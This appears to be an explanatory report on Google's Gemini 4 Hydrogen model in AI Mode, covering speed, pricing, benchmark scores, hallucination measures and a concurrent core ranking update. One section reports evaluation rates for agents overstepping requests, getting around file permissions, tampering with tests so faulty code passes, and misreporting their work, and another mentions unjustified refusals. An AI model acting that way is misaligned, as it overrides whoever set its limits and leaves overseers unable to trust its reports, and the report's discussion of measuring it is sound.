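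Few of these studies tested whether people understood more. One that did, *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026), gave eight people quizzes on mathematical proofs. They scored 80% on average with interactive help and 77.5% with an ordinary chatbot, a gap too small to be meaningful with so few people, but they clearly preferred the interactive version. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants rated an interactive diagram highest for helping them understand a model's reasoning and find errors in it. Visuals can also reduce comprehension. *Seeing to Think* (2026) cites earlier research in which fragmented layouts did so even though all the information was there.

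An interface may be most useful for asking the user questions. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a system that looks up the available options and then builds a form to collect the missing details. In a survey of reviewers, this cut the average exchange from 3.4 rounds to 1.2. The tasks involved databases for things like flights, hotels and shopping, so the figure may not apply to web search. But a form could also help the laptop buyer who forgot to mention a budget, by asking for budget and screen size at once.

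The researchers behind that system also found that an interface's appearance could mislead an AI judge into giving it a high score even when its controls couldn't submit what the user wanted. *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026) similarly complains that makers of generated teaching materials assume the interactive parts work and have few ways to check.

This is a particular problem for simulations. A reader can compare a sentence about braking distance with the page it links to, but in a driving simulation the same claim may be in code the reader never sees. If the model uses the wrong value for the grip of a wet road, the car will still brake smoothly but stop in the wrong place. One way to check a simulation is to enter a case with a known answer, such as a braking distance from an official road-safety table, before relying on its other results.

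## Speed, cost and measured ability

Speed matters in AI Mode because people wait for its answers. Google says Hydrogen completes tasks 2.5 times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Flash. 송 adds that Hydrogen was running at "high", its default thinking level, a detail some other reports left out.

### What "2.5 times faster" measures

The 2.5-times figure is for finishing a task, not for tokens written per second. A model writes one token after another, so the time it needs is roughly the number of tokens divided by its writing speed. A new model can finish sooner by writing fewer tokens, writing them faster, or both.

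Suppose, for illustration, that the old model needs 4,000 tokens for a task and writes 200 a second, so it takes 20 seconds. If the new model needs 2,000 tokens and writes 250 a second, it takes 8 seconds. It finishes the task 2.5 times as fast, although it writes tokens only 25% faster. The token count includes the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, which can be much longer than the answer itself.

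Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports measurements for two models from the same family, Neon and Carbon. Neon writes about 15% more tokens per task than Carbon, but it writes about 110 tokens a second compared with Carbon's 57, so it finishes in about 21 minutes while Carbon takes 36.

Hydrogen's speed, too, seems to come mostly from faster writing. According to 송, Google's partner companies found it 2 to 2.8 times as fast as 3.8 Flash in their own use, with 12% to 23% fewer tokens. That reduction alone would make a task only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. To be 2.5 times as fast, Hydrogen would also have to write about twice as many tokens a second as 3.8 Flash. This calculation assumes that the model spends the whole task writing, and the partners' results are not independent.

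Many tasks also include delays that a new model can't shorten, such as the time a search takes. For example, a hypothetical AI Mode answer might take five seconds, two for searching and three for the model. A model 2.5 times as fast would cut the three seconds to 1.2 and the total to 3.2, so the user would get the answer about 1.6 times as fast.

*Gemini 4 Hydrogen: Performance and Use Cases for Developers* (Fernandez, 2026), a guide from a Paris web agency, reports two independent speed measurements from sites that track models. Models.fyi recorded a wait of 0.40 seconds before the first token, then 150 tokens a second. Temperature2, using Artificial Analysis data at the highest thinking level, recorded a wait of 62.31 seconds, then 201 tokens a second. At these speeds, a 400-token answer would take about three seconds by the first measurement and more than a minute by the second.

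Fernandez warns against treating these as results of one test, because the methods, thinking levels and network routes differ. The long wait at the highest thinking level is probably mostly reasoning. At 201 tokens a second, the model could generate about 12,500 tokens in the 62 seconds before the reader sees a word. Neither site gives figures for 3.8 Flash under the same conditions, so their results can't confirm the 2.5 figure.

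### The four thinking levels

Developers can set Hydrogen's thinking level to low, medium, high or xhigh (extra high). Google introduced xhigh to its Gemini models with Hydrogen.

Google recommends low for processing requests in bulk, medium when someone is waiting for the answer, and the two upper levels for complex reasoning, according to Fernandez. Low is suitable for sorting ten thousand customer emails by subject. High is better for planning a job with many steps or checking several sources against each other. Fernandez sees no need for xhigh to copy three fields from an invoice.

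Raising Hydrogen's reasoning level from high to xhigh, the highest setting, improves its score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index by only three points, from 51 to 54, while the average cost per task rises 69%, from $1.87 to $3.16. The higher level may still be worth the money if a wrong answer would be expensive, for instance in a program that handles payments. It makes sense for developers to check first that the extra reasoning helps with their own kind of task.

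Longer reasoning doesn't always help. On a test of visual reasoning called GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis found that Neon scored 33.4% at high and 28.0% at xhigh, although its overall score was better at xhigh. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to correct a mistake, but also to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Developers have also been able to use Neon since 18 November. At the high level, it matches Carbon's index score of 60 and costs less than $3.88 per task, under half of Carbon's $7.76. Hydrogen at xhigh scores six points lower than Neon and saves at most 72 cents per task. Neon therefore looks like better value for hard problems than Hydrogen at its maximum level. Hydrogen makes more sense at lower levels, where it is cheap and quick.

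### What developers pay

Google charges developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens for Hydrogen. TrustList takes these figures from Google's pricing page, and ModelIndex.ai's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the same prices the day after the launch. The model costs 10% more through Google's European cloud service.

Gemini 3.8 Flash costs half as much until 31 December 2026, at $0.75 and $3.75. On 1 January its price doubles to match Hydrogen's.

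Fernandez calculates that a request in which Hydrogen reads 10,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs three cents, with 1.5 cents each for reading and writing. A million such requests cost $30,000. The same tokens currently cost half as much on 3.8 Flash.

Hydrogen may need fewer tokens for the same task, though. Google's partners reported using 12% to 23% fewer tokens overall. If that saving applies equally to input and output, a task on Hydrogen would cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as on 3.8 Flash until the end of December, and 12% to 23% less from January. A developer who cares only about cost therefore has reason to wait until January to switch.

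TrustList points out that Google counts thinking tokens as output, so developers pay the higher output price for reasoning that their users may never see. At xhigh, 12,500 tokens of reasoning would cost more than nine cents before the model wrote any of its answer. A model with a low token price can therefore still be expensive to use, so cost per task is a better guide than price per token.

Google halves the price for work that can wait and charges nearly double, $2.70 and $13.50, for requests that must not queue. It also gives a 95% discount on text the model processed in a recent request, such as a long set of instructions, but developers can't control when the discount applies.

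After 5,000 free requests a month, developers pay an extra $14 per 1,000 requests, or 1.4 cents each, to base answers on Google Search. A developer who copied AI Mode's fan-out and paid for five searches per question would spend seven cents on searches, more than twice what the model costs in Fernandez's example.

These are prices for outside developers, and Google's own cost of running Hydrogen in Search may be much lower. But longer reasoning and longer answers also raise that cost, so Google has a reason to keep both short.

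### The Intelligence Index

According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the current version of the Intelligence Index, the fifth, combines nine tests, including tests of very hard academic questions, scientific work in a command-line terminal, factual knowledge and the automation of business tasks. The index is a reasonable guide to how well a model handles difficult work of these kinds, but a model could gain several points without getting noticeably better at a different kind of task, such as finding a rainproof jacket for under $200.

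| Model and thinking level | Index score, November 2026 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Argon, high | 50 | $3.98 on the previous version of the index |
| Hydrogen, high | 51 | $1.87 |
| Hydrogen, xhigh | 54 | $3.16 |
| Carbon, high | 60 | $7.76 |
| Neon, xhigh | 61 | $6.44 |

The costs for Argon and Carbon use Google's standard prices and leave out the discounts it offered when it launched them.

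Hydrogen's one-point lead over Argon is too small to mean much, but Google's everyday model caught up in six weeks with what had been its strongest model at the end of September. Carbon and Neon are still well ahead, as are the leading models from other companies. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at their maximum settings, above Neon.

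Comparing Hydrogen with 3.8 Flash on the index takes more care, because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, used an earlier version of the index. It gave Argon 53 points, 12 more than 3.8 Flash at the high setting, which therefore had 41. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists ten tests for that earlier version, only some of which are still in the index.

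3.8 Flash's score of 41 and Hydrogen's score of 51 come from different versions of the benchmark, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a reliable measure of the gain. Argon was scored on both versions, which allows a better estimate. It was 12 points ahead of 3.8 Flash on the earlier version and is one point behind Hydrogen on the current one. If Argon's lead over 3.8 Flash has stayed about the same, Hydrogen is about 13 points ahead of 3.8 Flash. The new mix of tests could easily move this estimate by a few points either way, but a large gain is more likely than a small one.

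Hydrogen competes mainly with mid-priced models. Google compared it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra and said it equalled or beat some models, according to 송, citing The Verge. LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026) judges it a worthwhile replacement for 3.8 Flash that comes close to Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

However, LeMagIT also finds that Hydrogen uses too many tokens, and attributes this to its long chain of thought, which has become easier to read. The partners who reported using fewer tokens were comparing Hydrogen with its predecessor, 3.8 Flash, so it may still use more than its competitors. Argon had the same problem in September, when it averaged 62,000 output tokens per task, while GPT-6 Astra reached the same score with 27,000.

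### Google's own comparison with 3.8 Flash

Google's most striking result is on Terminal-Bench 4.1, where Hydrogen scored 57% and 3.8 Flash 18.2%. In Terminal-Bench, an agent types commands to complete a task on a computer, such as repairing a program or setting up a server. Software then checks whether the task is done, so the result is less open to dispute than a judge's comparison of two pieces of writing.

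Hydrogen completes about three times as many of these tasks, but it still fails 43% of them, down from about 82%. The failure rate is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to leave the model to work alone.

Carbon scored 64% on the slightly older Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis. The two versions may differ in difficulty, and scores also depend on the software that runs the agent. Still, Hydrogen appears much closer to Carbon than to 3.8 Flash at this kind of work, which is unusual for a model that costs so much less.

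송 lists Google's other scores for Hydrogen:

| Test | What it covers | Hydrogen's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Arena | In-depth research, data analysis and exploring large programs | Fifth place |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 58.8%, the best in its class |
| Vals tax agent test | Tax work | 52.3%, first overall |
| Vals legal research test | Legal research | 55.8%, joint first |
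| Multimodal Knowledge Agent | Office work with complex visual files | 53.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Agent tasks | 71.6% |

Google chose which results to publish, and it designed the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test itself. The list probably shows Hydrogen at its best.

The tax and legal results are the most relevant to search users, because people ask Google about tax and law. Hydrogen came first on the tax test with 52.3%, but that score is too low to justify filing a tax return based on one answer. The test's tasks are presumably much harder than ordinary tax questions, such as when the filing deadline is, so Hydrogen should do better on those.

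### Why the scores do not carry over to AI Mode

Nearly all these figures come from tests in which software sends requests directly to Hydrogen. AI Mode runs the same model inside Google's product, where several things can differ.

Google advises developers to use the medium thinking level when someone is waiting for an answer, as AI Mode users are. If Search follows the same advice, its users get less reasoning than Hydrogen used to score 51 or 54. Google may also vary the level by question, using a low one for the height of a mountain and a higher one for a question that needs an interactive tool. Applying an index score to AI Mode would therefore require knowing which level Search uses for that kind of question.

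Developers and people using Search could also get different versions of the model itself under the same name. Companies sometimes adapt or compress a model to make it cheaper to run in a particular product, and Google can update one version without updating the other.

Developers write their own prompts and may supply their own documents, while in AI Mode Google's engineers write the instructions and the ranking systems choose most of the material given to the model. This can make the answers better than expected from the test scores, because a model given three good reviews of a laptop can take the battery life from them instead of relying on its training. It can also make the answers worse if the reviews are out of date.

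The developer interface is still useful for comparing models. Someone could save the same 200 web pages, give them to both 3.8 Flash and Hydrogen at medium, and have people mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. That would show whether Hydrogen is better at reading sources and writing from them, which is most of what it does in AI Mode. It would not test the fan-out or the choice of links. The results would be worth saving, because Google Cloud lists Hydrogen as having short-term availability, according to Fernandez, though it had set no retirement date by 18 November.

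### Whether the model stays within its instructions

More capable agents can do more damage when they depart from what the user wanted, so Google also measured how often Hydrogen does this. 송 reports that, in the company's own evaluations, Hydrogen went beyond the request up to 81% less often than 3.8 Flash and fell short of it up to 79% less often. For example, an agent asked to fix one function goes beyond the request if it rewrites the whole file, and falls short if it fixes only half of the function.

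In tests of coding and tool use, Google also found one-twelfth as many unintended actions and shortcuts, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes. Hydrogen scored 96.7% on a separate test of whether agents are honest about their work.

Hydrogen improved least on arguably the most serious behaviour, which is getting around the limits on what it was allowed to do when a task was impossible or blocked. It was at best half as likely as 3.8 Flash to do this. An agent that lacks permission to read a file, for example, should report this rather than find another way in, which would overrule whoever set the permission.

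All but one of these results are relative, and a relative improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate. A twelvefold drop could be from 60% of tasks to 5%, or from 0.6% to 0.05%. The first would turn an unusable agent into one that needs supervision, while most users would not notice the second.

Google got these results on agent tasks, so they don't measure how often search answers are wrong. When AI Mode answers a question about winter jackets, the model has no test to tamper with or files to delete. The risk is greater in Antigravity, where Hydrogen edits a developer's code, and in the Gemini app, where it can draw on a user's Gmail and Drive.

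## Whether answers contain fewer hallucinations

Google's promise of fewer hallucinations seems to be about Hydrogen itself, not AI Mode's answers. The promise is plausible because earlier Gemini models made large gains on tests of factual accuracy. How much Search users would benefit from such a gain also depends on when Google shows an AI answer.

### Where the promise comes from

Hall (2026) reported the promise of fewer hallucinations on 13 November under the title *New Google AI mode cuts hallucinations and gives faster responses*. The longer headline on the article itself mentions fewer hallucinations and faster responses alongside the Gemini app, Search and AI Mode, so a reader could easily conclude that Google had measured fewer hallucinations in all three places.

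Hall's link to Kavukcuoglu's post about the model suggests that the claim came from Google's model developers rather than its Search team. It is unclear who at Google first made the claim, which test it is based on, and how large the drop in hallucinations was.

Google's page on the latest changes to Search describes Hydrogen's answers as "adaptive, visual, and easy-to-scan" but doesn't mention accuracy. If Google had measured a large fall in false statements in AI Mode, it would have had good reason to advertise it there. The omission is weak evidence, though, because companies leave many things off promotional pages.

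Google also said little about hallucinations in the previous default model. Creative Collaboration's *Google won’t say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article from May, says that hallucinations did not come up in the two-hour presentation at which Google introduced that model. The model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits, did not mention them either. Anthropic and OpenAI publish hallucination data. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, guessed that the model's performance "wasn't groundbreaking or we would have likely heard about it".

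A Google spokesperson replied that "hallucination rates have steadily fallen as core model capabilities advance". The company planned to publish more about its safety evaluations with the rest of the 3.5 series, which it expected to release in June.

Safety evaluations may not show whether answers contain fewer hallucinations. In its model card for 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind reports on the model's tone and on "unjustified refusals", which rose by 1.1 percentage points. That measure covers borderline requests that a model could safely have answered. A model can become too cautious about harm, and refuse more of these requests, without becoming more likely to decline to guess a fact it doesn't know, such as a date.

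### Four ways an answer can go wrong

Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* attributes hallucinations to the way a language model picks probable next words from patterns it learned in training. After "Harry", for example, it might write "Styles" or "Potter". A wrong date or price can fit the pattern of a sentence as well as the right one. The FAQ uses "hallucination" for anything Gemini gets wrong. That definition is broad, so it helps to separate the errors by cause.

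Suppose someone asks AI Mode when the town swimming pool opens on Saturday, and the correct answer is 8 a.m.

| Error | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The council's page gives 8 a.m., but the answer gives 7 a.m. | A model that reads the page more carefully |
| True statement without support | The answer gives 8 a.m. but links to a page about parking | A model that matches statements to pages better |
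| Invented source | The answer cites a visitor guide that the council never published | A model that cites only what it retrieved, or software that checks whether the source exists |
| Faithful report of a wrong page | The council's page still shows last year's time of 9 a.m., and the answer repeats it | A corrected page, or a better choice of pages |

Hydrogen has the most room to improve on false statements, because many of them come from misreading a page or filling a gap with a plausible guess. A true statement that the linked page doesn't support, such as a correct time, does the swimmer no harm on Saturday, but a reader who opens the link can't confirm it or tell whether the model guessed.

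According to Creative Collaboration, one study found 4,000 AI-fabricated references in nearly 3,000 medical research papers, and a database of legal hallucinations had reached 1,497 cases by May. Those counts don't isolate Gemini's share. AI Mode should invent fewer sources than a chatbot answering from memory, because Search supplies pages that exist, but the model could still name a non-existent report in its text.

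A better model helps least when the answer accurately repeats a page that is wrong. The best-known example is the 2024 AI Overview that advised people to put glue on pizza, based on an old Reddit joke. Search Engine World's *Gemini 3.5 Flash fast answers are not the same as honest answers* still uses it as shorthand for bad AI search. A better model would recognise the joke, but an out-of-date timetable looks like a current one, and the model can catch it only by noticing the date or finding a page with different information.

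### How the definition changes the size of the drop

A company can report quite different reductions in hallucinations for the same change of model, depending on whether it counts false statements or unsupported ones. The following hypothetical figures describe 100 statements by an old model and 100 by a new one, which makes half as many unsupported statements but repeats errors from web pages as often as before. Statements that cite an invented source count as unsupported.

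| Kind of statement | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | 80 | 87 |
| True but unsupported | 8 | 4 |
| False and unsupported | 6 | 3 |
| False but faithful to a wrong page | 6 | 6 |

Google's FAQ defines a hallucination as any false statement. By that definition, the number of hallucinations falls from 12 to 9, or 25%. If a hallucination is any unsupported statement, the number falls from 14 to 7, or 50%. If it is any statement that is false, unsupported or both, the number falls from 20 to 13, or 35%. The drop in false statements matters most to people who use Search to look up facts, such as when a pool opens.

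Answer length also matters, because a model with a lower error rate can still produce more false statements per answer if its answers are longer. For example, if the old model made 10 statements per answer and 3% were false, an average answer contained 0.3 false statements. A new model with 20 statements per answer and a 2% error rate would average 0.4. Google has promised more tables and richer answers, so this could happen in AI Mode.

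### Wrong answers and declined answers

Many tests of hallucination use short questions with one correct answer. A model can get each question right, get it wrong or decline to answer. Call the numbers R, W and D. Suppose that model A and model B each receive 100 questions:

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | R | 55 | 50 |
| Wrong | W | 40 | 20 |
| Declined | D | 5 | 30 |
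| Accuracy | R / (R + W + D) | 55% | 50% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | W / (R + W + D) | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong answers among attempted questions | W / (R + W) | 42% | 29% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | W / (W + D) | 89% | 40% |

Artificial Analysis uses the last formula to calculate the hallucination rate in its Omniscience test. VICE's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash is smart, fast and weirdly dishonest* quotes the company's definition, "how often the model answers incorrectly when it should have refused". By this measure, B's hallucination rate is less than half of A's, although B gives slightly fewer correct answers.

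Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a model gains one point for each right answer, loses k points for each wrong answer, and gets nothing for declining, A scores 55 − 40k and B scores 50 − 20k, so B is ahead whenever k is greater than 0.25. Someone settling a pub argument might prefer A. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together should prefer B, because a wrong answer would do much more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer would do good.

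The same scoring explains why models guess. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is better than declining only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess is worth making even if it is very unlikely to be right. With a penalty of one point, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only when it is more than 75% sure. Developers who reward only correct answers therefore train models to guess instead of declining. Niranjan Krishnan of the software company FPT made a similar point to Mashable, arguing that developers should aim for systems that can say "I don't know" instead of trying to eliminate hallucinations.

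The Omniscience hallucination rate can rise even when a model gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose an old model gets 50 questions right and 30 wrong and declines 20, while its successor gets 65 right and 25 wrong and declines 10. The rate rises from 60% to 71% because the successor declines a smaller share of the questions it can't answer. A company could therefore announce fewer hallucinations while Artificial Analysis reported a higher rate, and both would be correct.

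### What tests found for earlier Gemini models

Gemini 3 Flash was AI Mode's default model from December 2025 to May 2026. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports that it had a hallucination rate of 91% on Omniscience, meaning that when it didn't know an answer, it almost always made one up. Artificial Analysis also found that it had the highest accuracy of any model tested at the time.

The 91% rate counts only questions the model failed to answer correctly, so, as VICE points out, it does not mean that nine in ten of the model's answers were false. A model with that rate gives 41 wrong answers and declines four if it gets 55 of 100 questions right, but gives nine wrong answers if it gets 90 right. People ask Google many easy questions, so they would have seen far fewer made-up answers than the figure suggests.

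Gemini 3.5 Flash, the next default, did much better. Search Engine World reports a rate of 61%, an improvement of 31 points. (The published rates differ by 30, presumably because of rounding.) If both models answered 55 out of 100 questions correctly, the number of wrong answers would fall from 41 to 27. But the newer model still guessed more often than it declined when it lacked the answer.

For free users of AI Mode, who probably went straight from 3.5 Flash to Hydrogen, 61% is the most relevant baseline. Google's comparison used 3.8 Flash, which is newer but may not have hallucinated less than 3.5 Flash, since a stronger model can also guess more often.

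Omniscience tests what a model remembers from training, while AI Mode can look things up. FACTS Search, one of Google DeepMind's FACTS factuality tests, is a closer match because the model answers questions with the help of a search tool. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported results for Gemini 3 Pro, which subscribers could then select in AI Mode and which is stronger than the Flash models.

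| Test | What it measures | Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS, overall | Several kinds of factual task, including questions about images | 68.8% |
| FACTS Search | Answers written with a search tool | 83.8% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short answers from memory | 72.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best evidence here that a new model can make search answers more accurate. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3 Pro had a 55% lower error rate on FACTS Search, which tests the kind of work AI Mode does. If every answer that isn't correct counts as an error, the rate fell from about 36% to 16%. The gain was smaller when the models had to rely on memory. Errors fell by 35% on that part of FACTS, and accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% to 72.1%, which is 39% fewer failures.

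Google designed the FACTS benchmark and tested its own model on it. No model, including Google's, reached 70% overall, and models did worst on the questions about images. That weakness could affect people who search with a photograph.

Gemini 3 Pro also declined to answer much less often on FACTS Search than Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or two Claude 4.5 models, according to Creative Collaboration. More of the 16% it didn't answer correctly was therefore probably wrong answers rather than admissions that it had found nothing. Together with the Omniscience result for Gemini 3 Flash, this complicates the spokesperson's claim that hallucinations fall as capabilities advance. More capable models store more facts and interpret text better, so they have fewer occasions to make something up, but they don't necessarily decline more often when they lack an answer.

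Creative Collaboration says that AI Mode's answers may be accurate only 68.8% to 83.8% of the time, based on Gemini 3 Pro's scores on deliberately difficult questions. Those scores don't support the claim, because ordinary searches are usually easier, the lower score includes tasks that have little to do with them, and Gemini 3 Pro was not AI Mode's default model. AI Mode's accuracy could well be higher on everyday questions, and it could be lower on long answers that have to be right in every detail.

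None of these results is for Hydrogen. Two earlier model changes greatly reduced errors, which makes Google's promise believable, but the results don't show how large the latest reduction is. Hydrogen's high score for honesty about its own work doesn't show this either, because a model can accurately report which files it edited and still give the wrong opening time for a pool.

### Why the rate in Search can differ from the model's

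Google can lower the number of wrong answers by showing fewer answers, without changing the model. According to Google's help page for AI Mode, the product relies on web content "to improve factuality" and sometimes shows a set of links instead of an answer when confidence is too low.

For example, suppose AI Mode answers 100 questions and gets 15 wrong. Google then makes the confidence requirement stricter, and AI Mode shows only links for ten of those questions, including five it would have got wrong. It now gets 10 of 90 answers wrong, so its error rate falls from 15% to 11% with the same model. Five people have to open a page instead of getting a correct answer, which seems acceptable if the questions are about medicines or tax. A test that left out the ten questions with links would make the whole improvement look like the result of better answers.

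PPC Land's *Google's AI Overviews upgrade* (2026) reports that when Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews in January, Stein said the overviews would appear "for questions where it's helpful". If Google stopped showing them for a group of risky medical questions, their average accuracy would rise even if no answer had improved. A tester therefore has to record when no AI Overview appears.

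Google uses Hydrogen for only the hardest AI Overviews questions, which can make the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose the older model correctly answers 95 of 100 easy questions and 65 of 100 hard ones. Google then gives the hard ones to Hydrogen, which gets 80 right, so the total rises from 160 correct answers to 175. But anyone who compared the AI Overviews written by each model would find that Hydrogen was right 80% of the time and the older model 95%, and might conclude that Google had made the answers less accurate.

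Outside tests of Google's AI answers from before 12 November covered earlier models, so they can serve as a baseline but can't show what Hydrogen changed. Tests of the Gemini app are also a poor guide to AI Mode. Free users of the app get Hydrogen for only some prompts, so a tester with a free account may be grading another model's answers.

The error rate in Search deserves more attention than the rate in a chatbot, because people have less choice about seeing the answers. Klaudia Jaźwińska, a researcher at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, told Mashable that people who use Claude or ChatGPT have chosen to, while people who open Google are turning to the search engine they have always used. Jaźwińska thinks Google should therefore be more open than its rivals about what its AI gets wrong. That seems right, particularly for health and money, where Google says it holds web pages to a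 higher standard. Google attaches a general warning that AI responses may include mistakes. The warning is the same for the height of a mountain and the dose of a drug, so it doesn't help people decide which answers to check.

Small error rates also matter because AI Mode has so many users. If each of its billion monthly users asked one question a month and 1% of the answers contained a serious error, ten million people would receive such an answer every month. Cutting the rate to 0.5% would reduce that to five million, though no individual user would notice the change.

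### Testing the promise

An ordinary user can't tell from experience whether answers contain fewer hallucinations. Someone who asks 20 questions should expect two wrong answers if the error rate is 10% and one if it is 5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% by the usual statistical standard, a tester needs about 430 answers from each version of AI Mode. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7% takes about 1,350 from each. Asking both versions the same questions can reduce these numbers, but only if the tester saved the old version's answers before the switch.

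The tester also has to mark each statement twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether the linked page supports it. Both marks are needed because a correct guess can come with a useless link, and an accurate summary of last year's timetable can match its link but be out of date. Some questions should cover recent events, since Creative Collaboration describes chatbots as particularly bad at breaking news. Early reports often conflict, and a model can't find the correct version until someone publishes it.

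For a single answer, Owen sensibly advises opening the two or three links cited for the main claim, which takes a minute. This exposes an invented source or a page that doesn't support the statement, and usually a misread number. It won't expose errors in the page itself, so for anything expensive or dangerous the reader also needs a source that got its information independently, such as a phone call to the pool in the swimming pool example.

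## The core update and the effect on websites

Two changes at Google could explain a rise or fall in a website's traffic in mid-November. On 10 November, Google began a core update, which changed how it ranks web pages. Two days later, it made Hydrogen the default in AI Mode, which changed the model that writes AI Mode's searches and answers.

### What the core update changed

In a core update, Google revises several of its ranking systems together. A page can drop even if nobody has edited it, because Google now rates other pages higher. *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that this is not a penalty, so the page's owner has no violation to fix. Core updates can also affect Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles.

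Google announced the November update at about 1:07 p.m. New York time on 10 November and declared it complete at about 9:03 a.m. on 24 November. It covered every region and language. Google called it a regular update, meant to "better surface relevant, satisfying content for searchers from all types of sites". Almost any ranking change has that aim, so the description gives site owners little to act on. *Google November 2026 Core Update Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) lists two earlier core updates in 2026, in March and May.

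*The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) looks more specifically at losses in folders and subdomains built from templates. A travel site, for example, might have a folder of a thousand pages that differ only in the name of the town. Taylor writes a column on search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of getting sites to rank well. Panda was a 2011 update in which Google demoted sites with a lot of thin content.

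Google does not mention Hydrogen in its statement on the core update, and the three Google executives whom Schwartz quotes on Hydrogen do not mention the update. Google may have planned the two separately and released them in the same week by chance.

### Why the effects are hard to separate

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 October | Google announced more links, in more prominent places, in AI answers |
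| 10 November | The core update began |
| 12 November | Hydrogen became the default in AI Mode |
| 13–14 November | Site owners began to notice the core update's effects |
| 16 November | Schwartz reported that AI Mode's header no longer named the model |
| 24 November | The core update finished |
| 26–27 November | Thanksgiving and Black Friday |

The core update took several days to have a visible effect. According to Schwartz, the first impact seemed to come on Friday 13 November, and most people noticed it the next day. Because Hydrogen had arrived just before that weekend, a website owner could easily blame the model for a drop in traffic caused by a change in ranking.

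These dates leave about a day in which Hydrogen was live but few people had noticed changes in ranking. A company that asks AI Mode the same thousand questions every day could compare the sites linked on the morning of 12 November with those linked that evening. Most of the difference would probably be due to the model, though the comparison would be imperfect because Schwartz had seen large ranking movements before Google announced the update. A typical website gets too few clicks in a day to make this comparison with its own traffic.

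Outside data on the rankings may also be worse than usual. In *Google November 2026 Core Update Ranking Volatility* (2026), Schwartz found discussion of the update unusually muted, and suspected this was because third-party tools were struggling to track Google's rankings.

The effects of the core update and the switch to Hydrogen would overlap even if Google had made the two changes months apart, because AI answers depend on the core ranking systems. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* confirms this for AI Overviews. A page that falls in the rankings can therefore lose its link in an AI answer without any change of model. A page can also gain or lose a link while its rank for every search stays the same, if Hydrogen splits a question into different searches than the old model did.

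In May 2026, Google said it was continuing to improve how it shows and ranks links in AI answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026). A site can therefore lose its place in an answer because of these changes, even if neither the core update nor Hydrogen affected it.

### One site that kept its ranking and one that lost it

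Suppose two sites that review walking boots start November with identical figures for the same search phrase. Google counts an impression each time it shows a link to a site, and the click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. The figures are invented and cover only ordinary results, not links in AI answers.

| | Both sites before | Site A after | Site B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | 3 | 8 |
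| Impressions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Click-through rate | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Clicks | 800 | 500 | 200 |

Site A has lost 300 clicks although its rank for this phrase has not changed, so the owner should look at what else is on the results page. An AI Overview may now answer the question above the link, or a better Overview may have replaced an earlier one. If the question is hard enough for Google to use Hydrogen, the new model could be the cause. But a new row of shopping results or a rival's more attractive headline would produce the same figures.

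Site B has lost 600 clicks and fallen five places. Suppose the owner's older records show that the site's links in position 8 used to get a click-through rate of 3%. At that rate, the site would get 300 clicks in position 8, so the drop in rank accounts for 500 of the 600 lost. The other 100 need a different explanation, perhaps the same one as site A's. This split depends on the accuracy of the 3% estimate, which will be unreliable if the owner has few pages in position 8.

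Site B's fall in position is hard to attribute to Hydrogen, because Google has said that the model writes AI answers, not that it ranks ordinary results. Site A's case is less clear than it looks, because the core update may have lowered its rank for one of the searches that AI Mode runs behind the scenes, such as "walking boots tested in heavy rain", and so removed its link from the AI answer. The owner would then see fewer visits from AI Mode but no change in rank for any phrase they track.

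The pattern of losses across a site can also help identify the cause. If nearly all the losses are in one folder of templated pages, for short searches as well as long ones, the core update is the more likely cause. If they are spread over the whole site but concentrated in long questions with several parts, AI answers are more likely to be involved, because Google promotes Hydrogen for such questions.

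Seasonal changes in traffic make it hard to compare early and late November. *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (Southern, 2026) includes advice on reading holiday data, which shops in particular will need. For example, a boot shop that gets 8,000 clicks in both the first and last weeks of November appears unaffected by the update. But if its clicks rose by 20% between the same weeks last year, it should have expected 9,600 in the last week this year, so it is about 17% short.

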